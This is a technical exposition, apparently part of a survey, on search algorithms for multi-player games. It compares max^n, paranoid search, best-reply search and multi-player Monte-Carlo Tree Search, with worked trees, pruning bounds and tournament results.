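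Sturtevant tested speculative pruning in 30 games of three-player Chinese Checkers, considering only the ten most promising moves in each position. A six-ply search examined an average of 100,000 positions instead of 1.2 million, close to the 85,000 needed with perfect move ordering. The gains in card games were smaller. With a limit of 500,000 positions, the average search depth rose from 11.1 to 12.1 plies in Hearts and from 11.1 to 15.4 in Spades. These averages exclude searches that reached the end of the hand.

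The gain was smaller in Hearts, partly because the move ordering was poorer and the program often had to search pruned branches again. Hearts also disrupts the regular turn order that the method relies on, because the winner of each trick leads the next. Even when the order is regular, neither last-branch nor speculative pruning can use a result from more than N plies above, while alpha-beta has no such limit.

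### Opponents with other aims

Pruning makes max^n faster but doesn't change its assumption that all players care only about their own scores. As Cohen-Solal notes, players usually aim to finish with more points than their opponents rather than to get as many points as possible. If Player 1 can choose between final scores of (9, 11, 0) and (8, 6, 6), the second wins the game, but max^n predicts that Player 1 will take the first because it is worth one more point.

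A programmer can fix this example by changing what the vector records. In Sturtevant's pruning experiments, the evaluation functions took all the players' scores into account, so each player tried to maximise their lead instead of their own total. Another option is to record only wins and losses, but then every player who can't win becomes a potential kingmaker. Either way, the program has to guess each opponent's aim.

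Max^n can also handle alliances that are known in advance. Luckhardt and Irani proved that it still finds an equilibrium if the program treats each alliance as a single player whose score is the sum of its members' scores. The proof requires the alliances to stay the same throughout the search, so it doesn't cover opponents who cooperate only until they have caught the leader.

Schadd and Winands argue in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* that ignoring alliances can make max^n too optimistic. They used the cautious tie-breaking rule to reduce the problem, but it applies only when an opponent is indifferent between moves. An opponent who would give up even one point to hurt the root player can still make the prediction wrong.

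## Proofs about paranoid and best-reply search

Paranoid search assumes that every opponent will accept any loss to hurt the root player. This assumption is often wrong, but it reduces the game to a two-player game, so alpha-beta pruning works again and a complete search shows how many points the root player can guarantee. Best-reply search keeps part of the assumption and examines far fewer opponent moves.

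### The reduction to two players

Sturtevant and Korf treat the N − 1 opponents as a single coalition. The program works up the tree as in two-player minimax, except that the coalition makes N − 1 moves in a row. It takes the highest value at the root player's positions and the lowest at every opponent's.

In the following tree, three players share 10 points. Player 1 is the root player and moves L or R, Player 2 replies with a or b, and Player 3 ends the game with x or y.

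| Player 1 | Player 2 | If Player 3 plays x | If Player 3 plays y |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | a | (6, 3, 1) | (0, 10, 0) |
| L | b | (5, 2, 3) | (4, 1, 5) |
| R | a | (3, 4, 3) | (4, 4, 2) |
| R | b | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 2, 5) |

Under max^n, Player 3 plays x after L and a, since x gives it 1 point instead of 0, and y after L and b, since y gives it 5 instead of 3. Player 2 therefore gets 3 points from a and 1 from b, so it plays a. The same reasoning after R leads to (3, 4, 3). Player 1 therefore plays L, expecting 6 points rather than 3.

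Paranoid search uses only Player 1's entries. After L, the coalition can hold Player 1 to 0 by playing a and y. After R, it can't hold Player 1 below 3, so Player 1 plays R.

The two methods give different answers because of one outcome, (0, 10, 0), which Player 3 can reach only by giving up a point. If Player 3 wants as many points as possible, Player 1 gets 3 fewer points by being cautious. But if only winning counts, Player 3 has already lost once Player 2 answers L with a, and becomes a kingmaker who can make Player 1 win by playing x or Player 2 win by playing y. Player 1 then has good reason to worry. R isn't a safe way to win either, because if both opponents play for points, Player 2 wins by 4 points to 3.

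### What the paranoid value guarantees

If the program searches the whole tree, the paranoid value is the highest score that the root player can guarantee. This follows from the minimax guarantee, because the coalition could have chosen any reply the opponents make, whatever they want. The max^n value is not guaranteed, since Player 1 may play L expecting 6 points and get 0.

Sometimes a player needs a guarantee, as in Sturtevant's example of a player who will win a game of Hearts by taking fewer than ten more penalty points. At other times, a guarantee is a poor guide to choosing a move. In the Hearts deal where Player 1 leads the queen of spades, Player 1 takes six points if Player 2 is willing to take thirteen, and none otherwise. If Player 1 had another option that always gave them five points, paranoid search would choose it, although most people would risk the six.

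Sturtevant (2013), in *Lecture 9*, points out that paranoid search models opponents as willing to accept an arbitrarily large loss to impose an arbitrarily small penalty on the root player. This assumption does little harm in Chinese Checkers, where players can rarely make such a trade, but it works much less well in card games. Where opponents gain nothing by working together, paranoid search makes nearly the same predictions as max^n, and the program gets the extra pruning with almost no drawback.

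The moves that paranoid search predicts form an equilibrium of the two-player game against the coalition, but in general not of the original game. After R in the example, the coalition can hold Player 1 to 3 points by playing either a and x or b and y. If it plays b and y, Player 2 gets 2 points. Playing a would give Player 2 4 points whatever Player 3 did next, so in the original game Player 2 has no reason to play b.

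The guarantee also depends on how the program scores an outcome. Some programs use only the root player's score, while others subtract the opponents' scores from it. If the total is fixed, both methods lead to the same move. In the example, 3 points become 3 − 7 = −4 and 0 points become 0 − 10 = −10, so R is still better than L.

When the players' scores don't add up to a fixed total, paranoid search can choose a different move if it subtracts the opponents' scores from Player 1's than if it counts only Player 1's score. In Schadd and Winands's example, Player 2 can answer Player 1's first move with scores of (6, 2, 6) or (4, 1, 6), and the second with (7, 2, 9) or (5, 2, 1). With subtraction, the worst results are −3 for the first move and −4 for the second, so Player 1 chooses the first. If only Player 1's score counts, the worst results are 4 and 5, so Player 1 chooses the second. Subtraction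 therefore gives Player 1 the best guaranteed margin over the other players combined, but not necessarily the most guaranteed points.

### Why alpha-beta pruning works again

Suppose the program searches R first in the L/R tree and finds that it is worth 3. It then examines a and y under L, which give Player 1 nothing. Since the coalition can hold Player 1 to 0 after L, Player 1 will play R, and the program can skip the other three outcomes under L. It has examined five of the eight outcomes.

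This shortcut would be a mistake under max^n, which chooses L because of one of the skipped outcomes, (6, 3, 1), which Player 3 prefers to (0, 10, 0). Korf's example against deep pruning worked the same way, because Player 3's last move changed what Player 2 wanted to do. In paranoid search, Players 2 and 3 want the same thing, so a move that Player 3 rejects can't change Player 2's choice.

The best case follows from treating the coalition's N − 1 moves in each round as one combined move with b^(N−1) options. If the search covers d plies, it contains d/N rounds. To prove that the root player can get at least the paranoid value, the program needs one good move at each of the root player's turns, but has to check every combined reply. That takes b^(d(N−1)/N) positions at the bottom of the tree. To prove that the root player can't get more, it has to check every root player move but needs only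 one good combined reply to each, which takes b^(d/N) positions. The two sets share one position, so the total is:

b^(d(N−1)/N) + b^(d/N) − 1

For the L/R tree this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, as above. In larger trees with three or more players, the first term makes up almost the whole total. With 30 legal moves and six plies, that term is 810,000 positions for three players and 24.3 million for six, compared with 729 million without pruning. Pruning reduces the number of positions by a factor of 900 with three players but only 30 with six, because it saves a factor of b in each round, and six plies contain two rounds with three players but only one with six.

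Speculative pruning gives max^n the same best-case limit as paranoid search for large b. With 30 moves per position and a six-ply search, though, max^n searches roughly twice as many positions. Paranoid search's alpha-beta pruning also doesn't have the restrictions of speculative pruning, and it never has to return to a branch it skipped.

Sturtevant and Korf compared several methods on 200 trees from Sergeant Major, a three-player card game, each 15 plies deep. Shallow pruning reduced the number of positions about a hundredfold. A max^n method that also used the tricks already taken reduced it by a further factor of 19, and paranoid search needed a third as many positions as that method. Adding information about the tricks already taken to paranoid search reduced the number by another factor of 12. Most of the gain over an unpruned search therefore did not require assuming a coalition, at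 least in a game where past tricks limit the final scores.

In four-player Chinese Checkers, Schadd and Winands measured average depths of 4.0 plies for max^n and 5.9 for paranoid search in five seconds. The formula predicts at most 4.0 × 4/3, or about 5.3 plies, for paranoid search. It searched deeper than that partly because real trees are uneven. The program examined moves into the goal area first, and pieces can't leave that area, so these branches were smaller than average. Counting only completed plies also makes the comparison rough. The max^n program did not use speculative pruning, so the gap would be smaller between the best versions of both methods.

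With six players the depths were 4.0 and 4.9 plies, both short of the root player's next turn.

### When every move looks lost

A guarantee helps a program choose a move only if some moves guarantee more than others. Sturtevant describes a Hearts position in which two very different moves have the same paranoid value. Player 1 has led the nine of spades, and it is now the turn of Player 2, the root player, who holds the queen, six and two of spades and the twos of diamonds and hearts. Player 3 has the jack of spades, three high diamonds and the four of hearts.

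If Player 2 plays the six, Player 3 has to take the trick with the jack, and would normally win every remaining trick and collect all 17 penalty points. But if Players 1 and 3 form a coalition against Player 2, Player 3 can lead the four of hearts, which Player 1 takes with the five, collecting three penalty points. Player 1 then leads spades until Player 2 has to win a trick with the queen and ends up with thirteen points.

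If Player 2 plays the queen on the first trick, Player 2 likewise takes thirteen points. Paranoid search therefore rates the two cards equally and may play the queen at once, although with the six Player 2 would take no points unless Player 1 took three to rescue Player 3. A tie-breaking rule could prefer the six, but Sturtevant warns that the right choice won't always be this easy to recognise.

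Over a whole game the problem can affect every move. In Rolit, each player's score is the number of pieces they have at the end. Saito and Winands (2010), in *Paranoid proof-number search*, calculated the highest score each player could be sure of against a coalition on small boards. Saito (2010), in *Solving Difficult Game Positions*, also gives results for four players on the full board:

| Board | Players | Guaranteed scores in turn order | Sum of guarantees | Squares |
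|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2 | 7, 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 4×4 | 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 4×4 | 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 6×6 | 2 | 16, 20 | 36 | 36 |
| 6×6 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 36 |
| 6×6 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 36 |
| 8×8 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 64 |

In a two-player game, the points each player can guarantee add up to the whole board, because whatever one player can't secure, the other can. With three players on the 6×6 board, they add up to only one point. The second player is guaranteed that point because they place the last of the 32 pieces, and nobody can take it over afterward.

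These guarantees are a poor guide to what normally happens. In a million random games on the same board, the three players averaged 12.0, 13.5 and 10.5 points. But a program that searched the full tree under the paranoid assumption would give every opening move a value of 0, so it would have no basis for choosing between them.

Saito and Winands obtained the results with proof-number search, which answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the first player can guarantee at least one point. It concentrates on the parts of the tree where an answer seems easiest to prove. For the first player in the three-player 6×6 game, it evaluated 42 billion positions, while Saito estimated that ordinary paranoid search would need to evaluate at least 2.3 × 10^15. The coalition needs only one good reply to each of the root player's moves, and in Rolit it can often leave the root player with few moves.

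Schadd and Winands observe that the paranoid value generally becomes more pessimistic as a program searches deeper. This isn't a theorem, since a deeper search may also find a good move for the root player. More computing time normally helps a program distinguish between moves, but with paranoid search it can make them all look the same. MCTS may have the same problem if it uses the paranoid rule to select opponents' moves.

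### Best-reply search

Best-reply search (BRS) assumes that only one opponent at a time acts against the root player. The idea came from an evaluation function that Sturtevant had used for Chinese Checkers, which counted how many moves a player would need to finish if nobody else were on the board. The function worked well despite ignoring the opponents, so Schadd and Winands tried leaving most of the opponents' moves out of the search too.

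After each move by the root player, best-reply search lists every opponent's legal moves, as though each opponent were next to play. It keeps the move that is worst for the root player, lets the other opponents pass, and gives the root player another turn. In Schadd and Winands's example, Player 1's first option lets Player 2 reach positions worth 3 or 9 to Player 1, and Player 3 reach positions worth 5 or 2. The best reply is Player 3's move to the position worth 2. After Player 1's second option, the first reply the search examines is worth only 1, so alpha-beta pruning skips the others and Player 1 chooses the first option.

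In best-reply search, a round takes two plies regardless of the number of players. With N players and b legal moves each, the search considers b · (N − 1) opponent replies to each of the root player's moves, instead of b^(N−1) combinations of replies. With 30 legal moves and no pruning, one round leads to 1,800 positions with three players and 4,500 with six, compared with 27,000 and 729 million in a full search.

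Schadd and Winands proved the best case with the same argument as for paranoid search. The program needs one move at each of the root player's turns and has to check all b · (N − 1) replies, so the main term is (b · (N − 1))^(d/N), where d still counts plies of the original game. For 30 legal moves and six plies, the main terms are:

| Players | Rounds in six plies | Paranoid search | Best-reply search |
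|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 810,000 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 1 | 24.3 million | 150 |

With two players, the methods are identical. At a depth of six plies, best-reply search needs fewer positions with six players than with three, but only because six plies contain fewer rounds. Searching two full rounds with six players would require about 22,500 positions for best-reply search and 5.9 × 10^14 for paranoid search.

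Best-reply search (BRS) lets the program look further ahead for the root player than paranoid search does. In six-player Chinese Checkers, both reached about five plies in five seconds, but those plies included three root player moves in BRS and only one in paranoid search.

BRS makes this saving but loses the paranoid guarantee. It can overestimate what the root player can secure because it leaves out plans that need moves by two opponents in the same round. It can also underestimate it, because an opponent whose only legal moves would help the root player can pass instead. The BRS value is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the root player can secure.

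Many games also don't allow players to pass, so the program may evaluate positions that could never occur. This matters less in Chinese Checkers, where a skipped turn leaves a few pieces one move behind, than in Rolit, where a single move can change much of the board.

BRS doesn't work for trick-taking card games. If the player who should lead a trick passes, another player may lead a suit that the first player doesn't have. Some players will then have more cards than others, and the rules don't cover what happens when one of them runs out. The scoring is also wrong, since a trick that should contain four hearts may contain only two and so count for two points instead of four.

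### Repairing the illegal positions

As a remedy, Schadd and Winands suggested that, instead of passing, the other opponents could play the first move in the ordering that the program already uses for pruning. In *Best-Reply Search in Multi-Player Chess*, Esser (2012) proposed four variants of BRS. In *Improving Best-Reply Search*, Esser, Gras and colleagues developed Schadd and Winands's suggestion into a method they named BRS+.

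In BRS+, every opponent moves in the proper order, so every position the program reaches is legal. One opponent may choose any legal move, and the other N − 2 play the move that the move ordering selects. The program tries each opponent in turn as the one with a free choice and keeps the result that is worst for the root player. The number of combined replies is still at most b · (N − 1), so the best case grows at the same rate as for BRS, though computing the selected moves takes some time.

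Turn order matters in Four-Player Chess, the game they used. A player in check can lose their king before they can respond, because the opponent who can capture it may move first. A search that skips turns can easily misjudge such a threat.

The result of BRS+ depends on which moves the ordering recommends. Suppose that in the L/R tree it recommends b for Player 2 and whichever of x and y gives Player 3 more points. After L, if Player 2 chooses freely, the outcomes are (6, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 5). If Player 3 chooses freely, Player 2 plays b and the outcomes are (5, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 5). The lowest score for Player 1 is 4, so L now looks better than R, which is still worth 3. The search never reaches (0, 10, 0), because that would require both opponents to depart from the recommended moves.

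If the ordering's move for Player 2 is move a instead, Player 3 can reach that outcome when choosing freely. L is then worth 0, so the program plays R, as in paranoid search.

In a complete search, BRS+ never gives a lower value than paranoid search, because it considers only some of the coalition's legal replies. It can give a higher value, as it did for L, so the root player can't rely on getting the BRS+ value.

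Esser and colleagues considered two ways of ordering the moves. The first ranks attacks on the root player first, so it may place taking the root player's pawn above taking another opponent's queen. The second ranks the most valuable capture first, whichever player owns the piece, so it may favor taking that queen even when the root player is about to win and the opponent should be taking the root player's bishop. If the top-ranked move is worse than passing would have been, BRS+ can play worse than the version that allows illegal positions.

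## What Monte-Carlo Tree Search computes with several players

Max^n, paranoid search and best-reply search all value a position by one predicted line of play. MCTS values it by the average result of all simulations through it. Given enough simulations, nearly all of them follow the moves the players prefer, and the average approaches the value of that line. But with three or more players, two moves that are equal or nearly equal for an opponent can have very different values for the root player. The average then depends on how the program has divided its simulations between those moves.

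### Max^n by sampling

The ordinary multi-player version of MCTS, which Nijssen calls MCTS-max^n, backs up a vector of scores, one per player, and applies UCT to the entry of the player to move. Each player maximises their own entry, as in max^n. A node needs to store only the score of the player who chose the move leading to it, because only that player compares the node with its alternatives.

Sturtevant uses a small tree to show what this version computes. Player 1 moves left or right, and Player 2's reply ends the game. After left, the replies are worth (2, 4, 4) and (6, 3, 1) to Players 1, 2 and 3. After right, they are worth (3, 3, 4) and (8, 1, 1). Player 2 prefers 4 points to 3 on the left and 3 points to 1 on the right, so Player 1 can expect 2 points from left and 3 from right, and goes right. UCT reaches the same answer as max^n. It still tries Player 2's worse replies occasionally,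 but the number of these visits grows only as the logarithm of the total number of visits, so their effect on the average fades.

If (6, 3, 1) is changed to (6, 4, 0), Player 2 gets 4 points from either reply on the left. The two averages are then equal, so the bonus for less-visited moves makes the program divide its visits evenly between them. The value of left becomes the average of the two vectors, (4, 4, 2), and Player 1 now prefers left, worth 4 points, to right, worth 3. Max^n would value left at either 2 or 6 for Player 1, depending on its tie-breaking rule.

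Sturtevant (2008) concludes from this analysis that UCT computes a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players may choose between moves at random, whereas max^n computes an equilibrium without random choices. The example is a mixed-strategy equilibrium because Player 2 can't get more than 4 points by changing the proportions, and Player 1 would lose a point on average by going right. Other proportions also work as long as Player 2 picks (2, 4, 4) no more than three times in four, since left is then at least as good as right for Player 1.

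A mixture of two equilibria is not the same as a mixed equilibrium, and it can leave a player worse off than either of the two. Sturtevant (2013), in *Lecture 8*, gives a tree in which Player 1's first option lets Player 2 choose between (3, 5, 2) and (1, 5, 4), and the second leads to (2, 6, 2). Max^n finds a different equilibrium for each way of breaking Player 2's tie. UCT would value the first option at (2, 5, 3), so it would treat an even chance of 3 points or 1 for Player 1 as equal to a certain 2.

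### Conditions on the equilibrium result

Sturtevant's argument assumes unlimited search and perfectly accurate payoffs. Playouts between weak players give inaccurate payoffs, but these errors disappear if the tree grows to the end of the game along every relevant line of play. But more simulations can't correct a score vector that doesn't match the players' preferences.

The program also doesn't play the mixed strategy it computes, because it picks its final move deterministically. Its opponents may not choose at random either. Player 1 goes left because the search averages Player 2's tied replies, as if Player 2 chose between them at random. If Player 2 instead always replies with the move that leads to (2, 4, 4), Player 1 gets 2 points, although going right would have guaranteed at least 3.

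The UCT formula produces the even split regardless of Player 2's habits. Suppose four different moves led to (2, 4, 4) and only one to (6, 4, 0). UCT would visit all five equally often, the average for Player 1 would fall to 2.8, and Player 1 would go right. UCT also splits its visits evenly among a kingmaker's moves. If seven of the kingmaker's ten moves let Player 1 win and three let Player 2 win, the position is worth 0.7 to Player 1. That estimate is reasonable when nothing is known about the kingmaker, but poor if the kingmaker always attacks the leader. When the tied moves lead to further play instead of fixed payoffs, their averages fluctuate during the search, and the split may be uneven.

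The result depends on players taking turns. Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, argue that when all players move at once, UCT does not in general converge to an equilibrium, and that an opponent can exploit the strategy it settles on. The result therefore does not apply to Pommerman or Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously.

### Averages on a small budget

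The L/R tree from the comparison of max^n and paranoid search shows how far a short search can be from the equilibrium. Under max^n, L is worth 6 points to Player 1 and R is worth 3. But if the simulations visit all the replies equally often, L gives Player 1 an average of (6 + 0 + 5 + 4) / 4 and R gives (3 + 4 + 5 + 3) / 4. Both come to 3.75. The moves separate only once the program has learned which replies the opponents prefer, and the average may first move in the wrong direction:

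| Replies in the simulations | Value of L for Player 1 | Value of R for Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both opponents choose at random | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Player 2 chooses the better reply, Player 3 still chooses at random | 3 | 3.5 |
| Both opponents choose their better replies | 6 | 3 |

The middle row shows a likely stage of the search. After L, Player 2's two replies are worth 6.5 and 1.5 points to Player 2 while Player 3 plays at random, a difference that shows up quickly. Player 3 then has to choose between moves worth 1 point and 0, and its positions get fewer visits because they lie one ply deeper. If the program divides scores by 10 to fit the UCT formula, the difference between Player 3's moves is only 0.1. With C = 1, about 35 of the first 100 visits to that position would still go to Player 3's worse move, and Player 1's average there would be 3.9 instead of 6. With C = 0.2, the average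 would be about 5.5.

Those figures assume exact payoffs. Playouts that return only a win or a loss are much noisier. If two moves each win about half their playouts but their true winning chances differ by ten percentage points, the program needs about 200 playouts of each before the difference is twice its standard error.

In a two-player game with a fixed total, two replies that differ by 0.1 for the opponent also differ by 0.1 for the root player, so averaging them produces a small error. In the L/R tree, however, Player 3's choice changes Player 3's score by one point and Player 1's by six. The program may need many visits to find which move is better for Player 3, and until it does, its estimate of the root player's score can be badly wrong.

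Adding players leaves fewer visits to resolve these choices. If half the visits to each position again follow its most visited move, Nijssen's Chinese Checkers program, searching for a quarter of a second, visits the last opponent's position on that line about 250 times in the three-player game and 19 times in the six-player game. That is eight visits per legal move with three players but less than one with six, which gives the program almost no information about what the last opponent prefers.

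Averages also adjust slowly when a player's choices change. Suppose the first 100 visits to the position after L and a were split evenly, giving Player 1 an average of 3, and Player 3 chose the better move every time after that. Counting from that point, the average would take 200 visits to reach 5 and 2,900 to reach 5.9. Max^n replaces the old value as soon as it has compared Player 3's moves.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, studied this weakness in two-player games. They built artificial trees with two moves per position, each with a hidden winning strategy that had only a few critical moves. The time UCT took to find the strategy grew exponentially with the depth of those moves, and averaging made UCT slow to recover from early poor choices. The opponent added to the delay by continually switching between replies in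 search of a better one. If the same holds with more players, each added opponent makes the problem worse by pushing the root player's next critical move one ply deeper.

Ramanujan and colleagues found similar evidence in chess, where they replaced UCT's playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. Even with 50,000 iterations per move, UCT played only about as well as a two-ply minimax search using the same function. In many chess positions, one reply punishes a natural-looking move, and averaging over all the replies understates the danger until the search has concentrated on that one. In 52% of the 50 grandmaster games they examined, there was at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches gave significantly different values for the best move.

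Without an evaluation function, the result reversed and UCT beat minimax. Minimax had only the rules and one random playout for each unfinished position at the bottom of its tree. UCT with random playouts scored between 74% and 96% against it when both searched roughly the same number of positions. Averaging therefore weakens a program that could have had a good estimate of each position, but helps one that has only unreliable playouts.

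### The paranoid rule in MCTS

A program can change its assumption about the opponents without changing the rest of MCTS. Nijssen implemented a paranoid version, which Cazenave had suggested in 2008. At the root player's positions, MCTS-paranoid uses the ordinary UCT formula. At every opponent's position, it selects the move with the highest value of:

v = (1 − x) + C · √( ln(n_parent) / n_child )

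Here x is the root player's average instead of the average of the player to move, so 1 − x is the opponents' combined share of the points. The opponents try to maximise that share and ignore how they divide it.

Nijssen illustrates the rule with the visit counts from the earlier tree of 100 simulations. Player 1 has chosen the move with 61 visits, and Player 2 has three replies. With C = 0.2, the paranoid formula gives the values below. The last two columns show the ordinary formula applied to Player 2's own results in that tree.

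| Visits to the reply | Player 1's average | v, MCTS-paranoid | Player 2's average | v, MCTS-max^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.278 | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.832 | 0.167 | 0.332 |
| 36 | 0.167 | 0.901 | 0.375 | 0.443 |

Both rules select the reply with 36 visits, but for different reasons. MCTS-paranoid selects it because it leaves Player 1 the least, and would select it even if it were the worst reply for Player 2. At Player 3's turn, the paranoid formula gives 0.915, 0.932 and 0.857 to moves with 17, 11 and 7 visits, so the program follows the one with 11. That move has a slightly worse record for the coalition than the move with 17 visits, but its larger bonus outweighs this. The playout then runs in the usual way, so the opponents act as a coalition only inside the stored tree.

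The coalition makes this a two-player game, so the two-player convergence result applies, and MCTS-paranoid converges to the paranoid value with unlimited search. In the L/R tree, its estimates for both moves start at 3.75, as in MCTS-max^n, but L then falls to 0 and R to 3, so it plays R.

This version has one advantage when playouts are scarce. Every choice the coalition makes matters as much to the root player as to the coalition, so two moves that are nearly equal for the coalition can't lead to very different scores for the root player. After L and a, the coalition compares outcomes that give Player 1 either 6 points or 0, and a few visits are enough to show which one it prefers. The program learns the preferences it assumes its opponents have faster, although those assumptions may be wrong.

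With a large search budget, MCTS-paranoid can become as pessimistic as paranoid search, and the average values of all the root moves may fall towards 0. The visit counts may then reflect only how long each move took to refute, which can still be useful against opponents who haven't formed a coalition.

### Best replies in MCTS

MCTS-BRS puts all the opponents' moves into a single layer of the tree and selects among them with the paranoid formula. In Nijssen's example, Player 1 has made a move with 61 visits. The four possible replies are:

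| Opponent who moves | Visits | Player 1's average | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | 11 | 0.364 | 0.759 |
| Player 2 | 17 | 0.353 | 0.745 |
| Player 3 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.725 |
| Player 3 | 25 | 0.320 | 0.761 |

The program selects Player 3's reply with 25 visits, Player 2 skips a turn, and Player 1 moves again. If the most visited move at each turn receives half the visits, Player 1's second turn receives a quarter of the playouts however many players there are, compared with a sixty-fourth in a full six-player tree. The real gain is probably smaller, because the program has to divide its visits among the moves of all five opponents in a single layer. In six-player Chinese Checkers, there are well over a hundred such moves.

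MCTS-BRS converges to the value of best-reply search. Its playouts may begin from illegal positions because opponents skip turns, and Nijssen suggests this makes the results less reliable.

### Why MCTS gains less from a false assumption

The paranoid assumption causes errors, but in a minimax-style search it compensates for them by allowing alpha-beta pruning. Baier and Kaisers attribute the strength of paranoid search and BRS at short time limits to this pruning, which lets both searches reach more of the root player's moves.

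MCTS does not use alpha-beta pruning. Each simulation follows one path through the tree and adds about one position, whether the opponents' moves come from the max^n rule or the paranoid rule. In five seconds of three-player Chinese Checkers, Nijssen measured almost the same median number of playouts for the three MCTS versions tested, between 22,163 and 22,765. The largest difference was in the six-player game, where MCTS-paranoid completed about a quarter more playouts than MCTS-max^n, far too few to search another full ply.

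BRS also loses part of its advantage in MCTS. Reaching the root player's next turn inside the tree matters less, because every playout continues to the end of the game and includes many of the root player's later moves, though it chooses them crudely. Nijssen uses these two arguments to explain why max^n was the weakest assumption in his minimax-style programs but generally the strongest in MCTS.

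### Proving wins inside the tree

MCTS doesn't need to average playouts when it can prove the result of a position. Winands, Björnsson and Saito introduced MCTS-Solver for two-player games in 2008. When a simulation reaches the end of the game inside the tree, the program records the result as certain and checks whether it also settles the position before it. A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move is a proven win, and a proven loss if every move is a proven loss. A proof can replace thousands of playouts that were slowly converging on the same answer. In the board game Lines of Action, MCTS-Solver won 65% of its games against ordinary MCTS.

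Nijssen extended the method to more players. A position is still a proven win for the player to move if one of their moves wins. If every move leads to a win for the same opponent, the position is a proven win for that opponent. A kingmaker's position satisfies neither condition, because some moves let one opponent win and others let another win. Nijssen tried three ways of dealing with it:

- The standard rule leaves the position unproven and continues to use its average.
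- The paranoid rule assumes that an opponent will never let the root player win. If that leaves only one possible winner, the program records a proven win for that player.
- The first-winner rule gives the win to whichever possible winner comes next in the turn order after the kingmaker.

Suppose Player 1 is the root player and Player 3 is the kingmaker, who can let either Player 1 or Player 2 win. The paranoid rule records a win for Player 2. Because Player 2 moves just before Player 3, the program also wrongly concludes that Player 2 can force a win by moving to this position, when Player 3 might let Player 1 win instead. Nijssen designed the first-winner rule to prevent this error. It records a win for Player 1, so the program doesn't overestimate Player 2's move. However, it still treats the result as certain before Player 3 has chosen the winner.

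Nijssen tested the rules in Focus, the only one of his four games that can end suddenly, which is where a solver should help most. The programs had 2.5 seconds per move, and each figure comes from 3,360 games against MCTS without a solver:

| Rule | Two players | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.0% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| Paranoid | 51.9% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| First-winner | 52.8% | 51.5% | 43.4% |

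The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points. A two-player game has no kingmakers, so the small differences in that column come from chance and computing overhead. With four players, both rules for guessing the kingmaker's choice made the program clearly weaker than it was with no solver. A false proof stays in the tree and can produce more false proofs above it, whereas a wrong average can improve with further simulations.

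In Nijssen's experiment with the game Focus, the standard rule's gain was small, but no smaller with three or four players than with two. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues, 2025) remarks that solvers have so far brought only limited improvements in multi-player games. In Nijssen's experiment, the small gain may be due to Focus rather than to the number of players.

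Kowalski and colleagues' method directs simulations towards positions that look easy to prove. For each player, the program keeps a proof number, which is the smallest number of unresolved positions at the bottom of the tree that would have to be wins for that player to prove a win. At the player's own turn, this is the smallest proof number among the available moves, because one winning move is enough. At anyone else's turn, the program adds the proof numbers of all the moves, because the player has to win after every one of them. The program then gives a bonus in the UCT formula to moves with low proof numbers for the player whose turn it is.

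With tuned settings, this method won about 80% or more of its matches against programs without the proof-number bonus in eight of eleven two-player board games. The calculation works for any number of players, but proofs become harder to find as players are added. If each player has 30 legal moves, proving that a player can win on their next turn requires a winning answer to each of 30 replies with one opponent, and to each of 900 combinations of replies with two. A kingmaker's position never counts as a proven win for anyone, as under Nijssen's standard rule. Kowalski and colleagues left tests with more than two players to future work.

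Cohen-Solal resolves kingmaker positions differently in Unbounded Max^n, a search that repeatedly extends the most promising line instead of stopping at a fixed depth. Once the program has solved all of a beaten player's moves, it predicts the move with the best final score for that player, breaks any tie in favor of the move it has selected most often, and treats the position as solved. If the program records only wins and losses, the beaten player's scores are all equal, so the number of earlier selections determines which winner it predicts.

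## Tournaments between search programs

Between 2000 and 2013, researchers played max^n, paranoid search, best-reply search (BRS) and MCTS against one another in well over 100,000 games. They wrote most of the evaluation functions by hand, so these results don't settle how MCTS fares against programs with good learned evaluations, which Cohen-Solal tested in 2026.

A fair match has to rule out any advantage from the seating order. Two programs can fill the seats of a three-player game in eight ways, two of which put the same program in every seat. Researchers played the other six equally often. The number of arrangements that include both programs rises to 14 with four players and 62 with six. Two equally strong programs would each win 50% of the games, and three would each win a third.

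### Max^n against paranoid search

Sturtevant first published his comparison of max^n and paranoid search in 2002. His programs played Chinese Checkers on a small board with six pieces per player, and could examine 250,000 positions per move. Max^n didn't yet have speculative pruning.

| Players | Games won by paranoid search | Average depth, paranoid | Average depth, max^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.6% | 4.9 plies | 3.1 plies |
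| 4 | 59.3% | 4.0 plies | 3.2 plies |
| 6 | 58.2% | 4.6 plies | 3.9 plies |

When paranoid programs lost, they were also closer to finishing than losing max^n programs. In three-player games, they were 3.5 moves away on average, compared with 4.9 for max^n.

Search depth explains only part of this advantage. When both programs searched exactly four plies in the three-player game, paranoid search still won 56.5% of 600 games. When both considered only the six most promising moves in each position, paranoid search averaged 8.2 plies to max^n's 5.8 and won 71.4% of games. This extra depth usually let paranoid search, but not max^n, reach the root player's third turn, which comes on the seventh ply.

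An experiment on the full-size board also suggests that this turn matters. Both programs considered ten moves per position and could examine up to 500,000 positions. With speculative pruning, max^n averaged 6.2 plies against 8.0 for paranoid search, and won 35% of the games. Sturtevant then let max^n skip more positions than was safe, so it sometimes computed the wrong value. It averaged 7.6 plies and won 48%. He concluded that reaching the seventh ply was worth much more than the extra half ply that paranoid search still had.

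Considering fewer moves in order to search deeper doesn't always work. In Abalone, where players push one another's pieces off the board, Sturtevant couldn't rank the moves well enough, so a program that considered only some of them missed the best ones and played very badly. He also reports preliminary evidence that with several players, a broad, shallow search is often better than a deep, narrow one.

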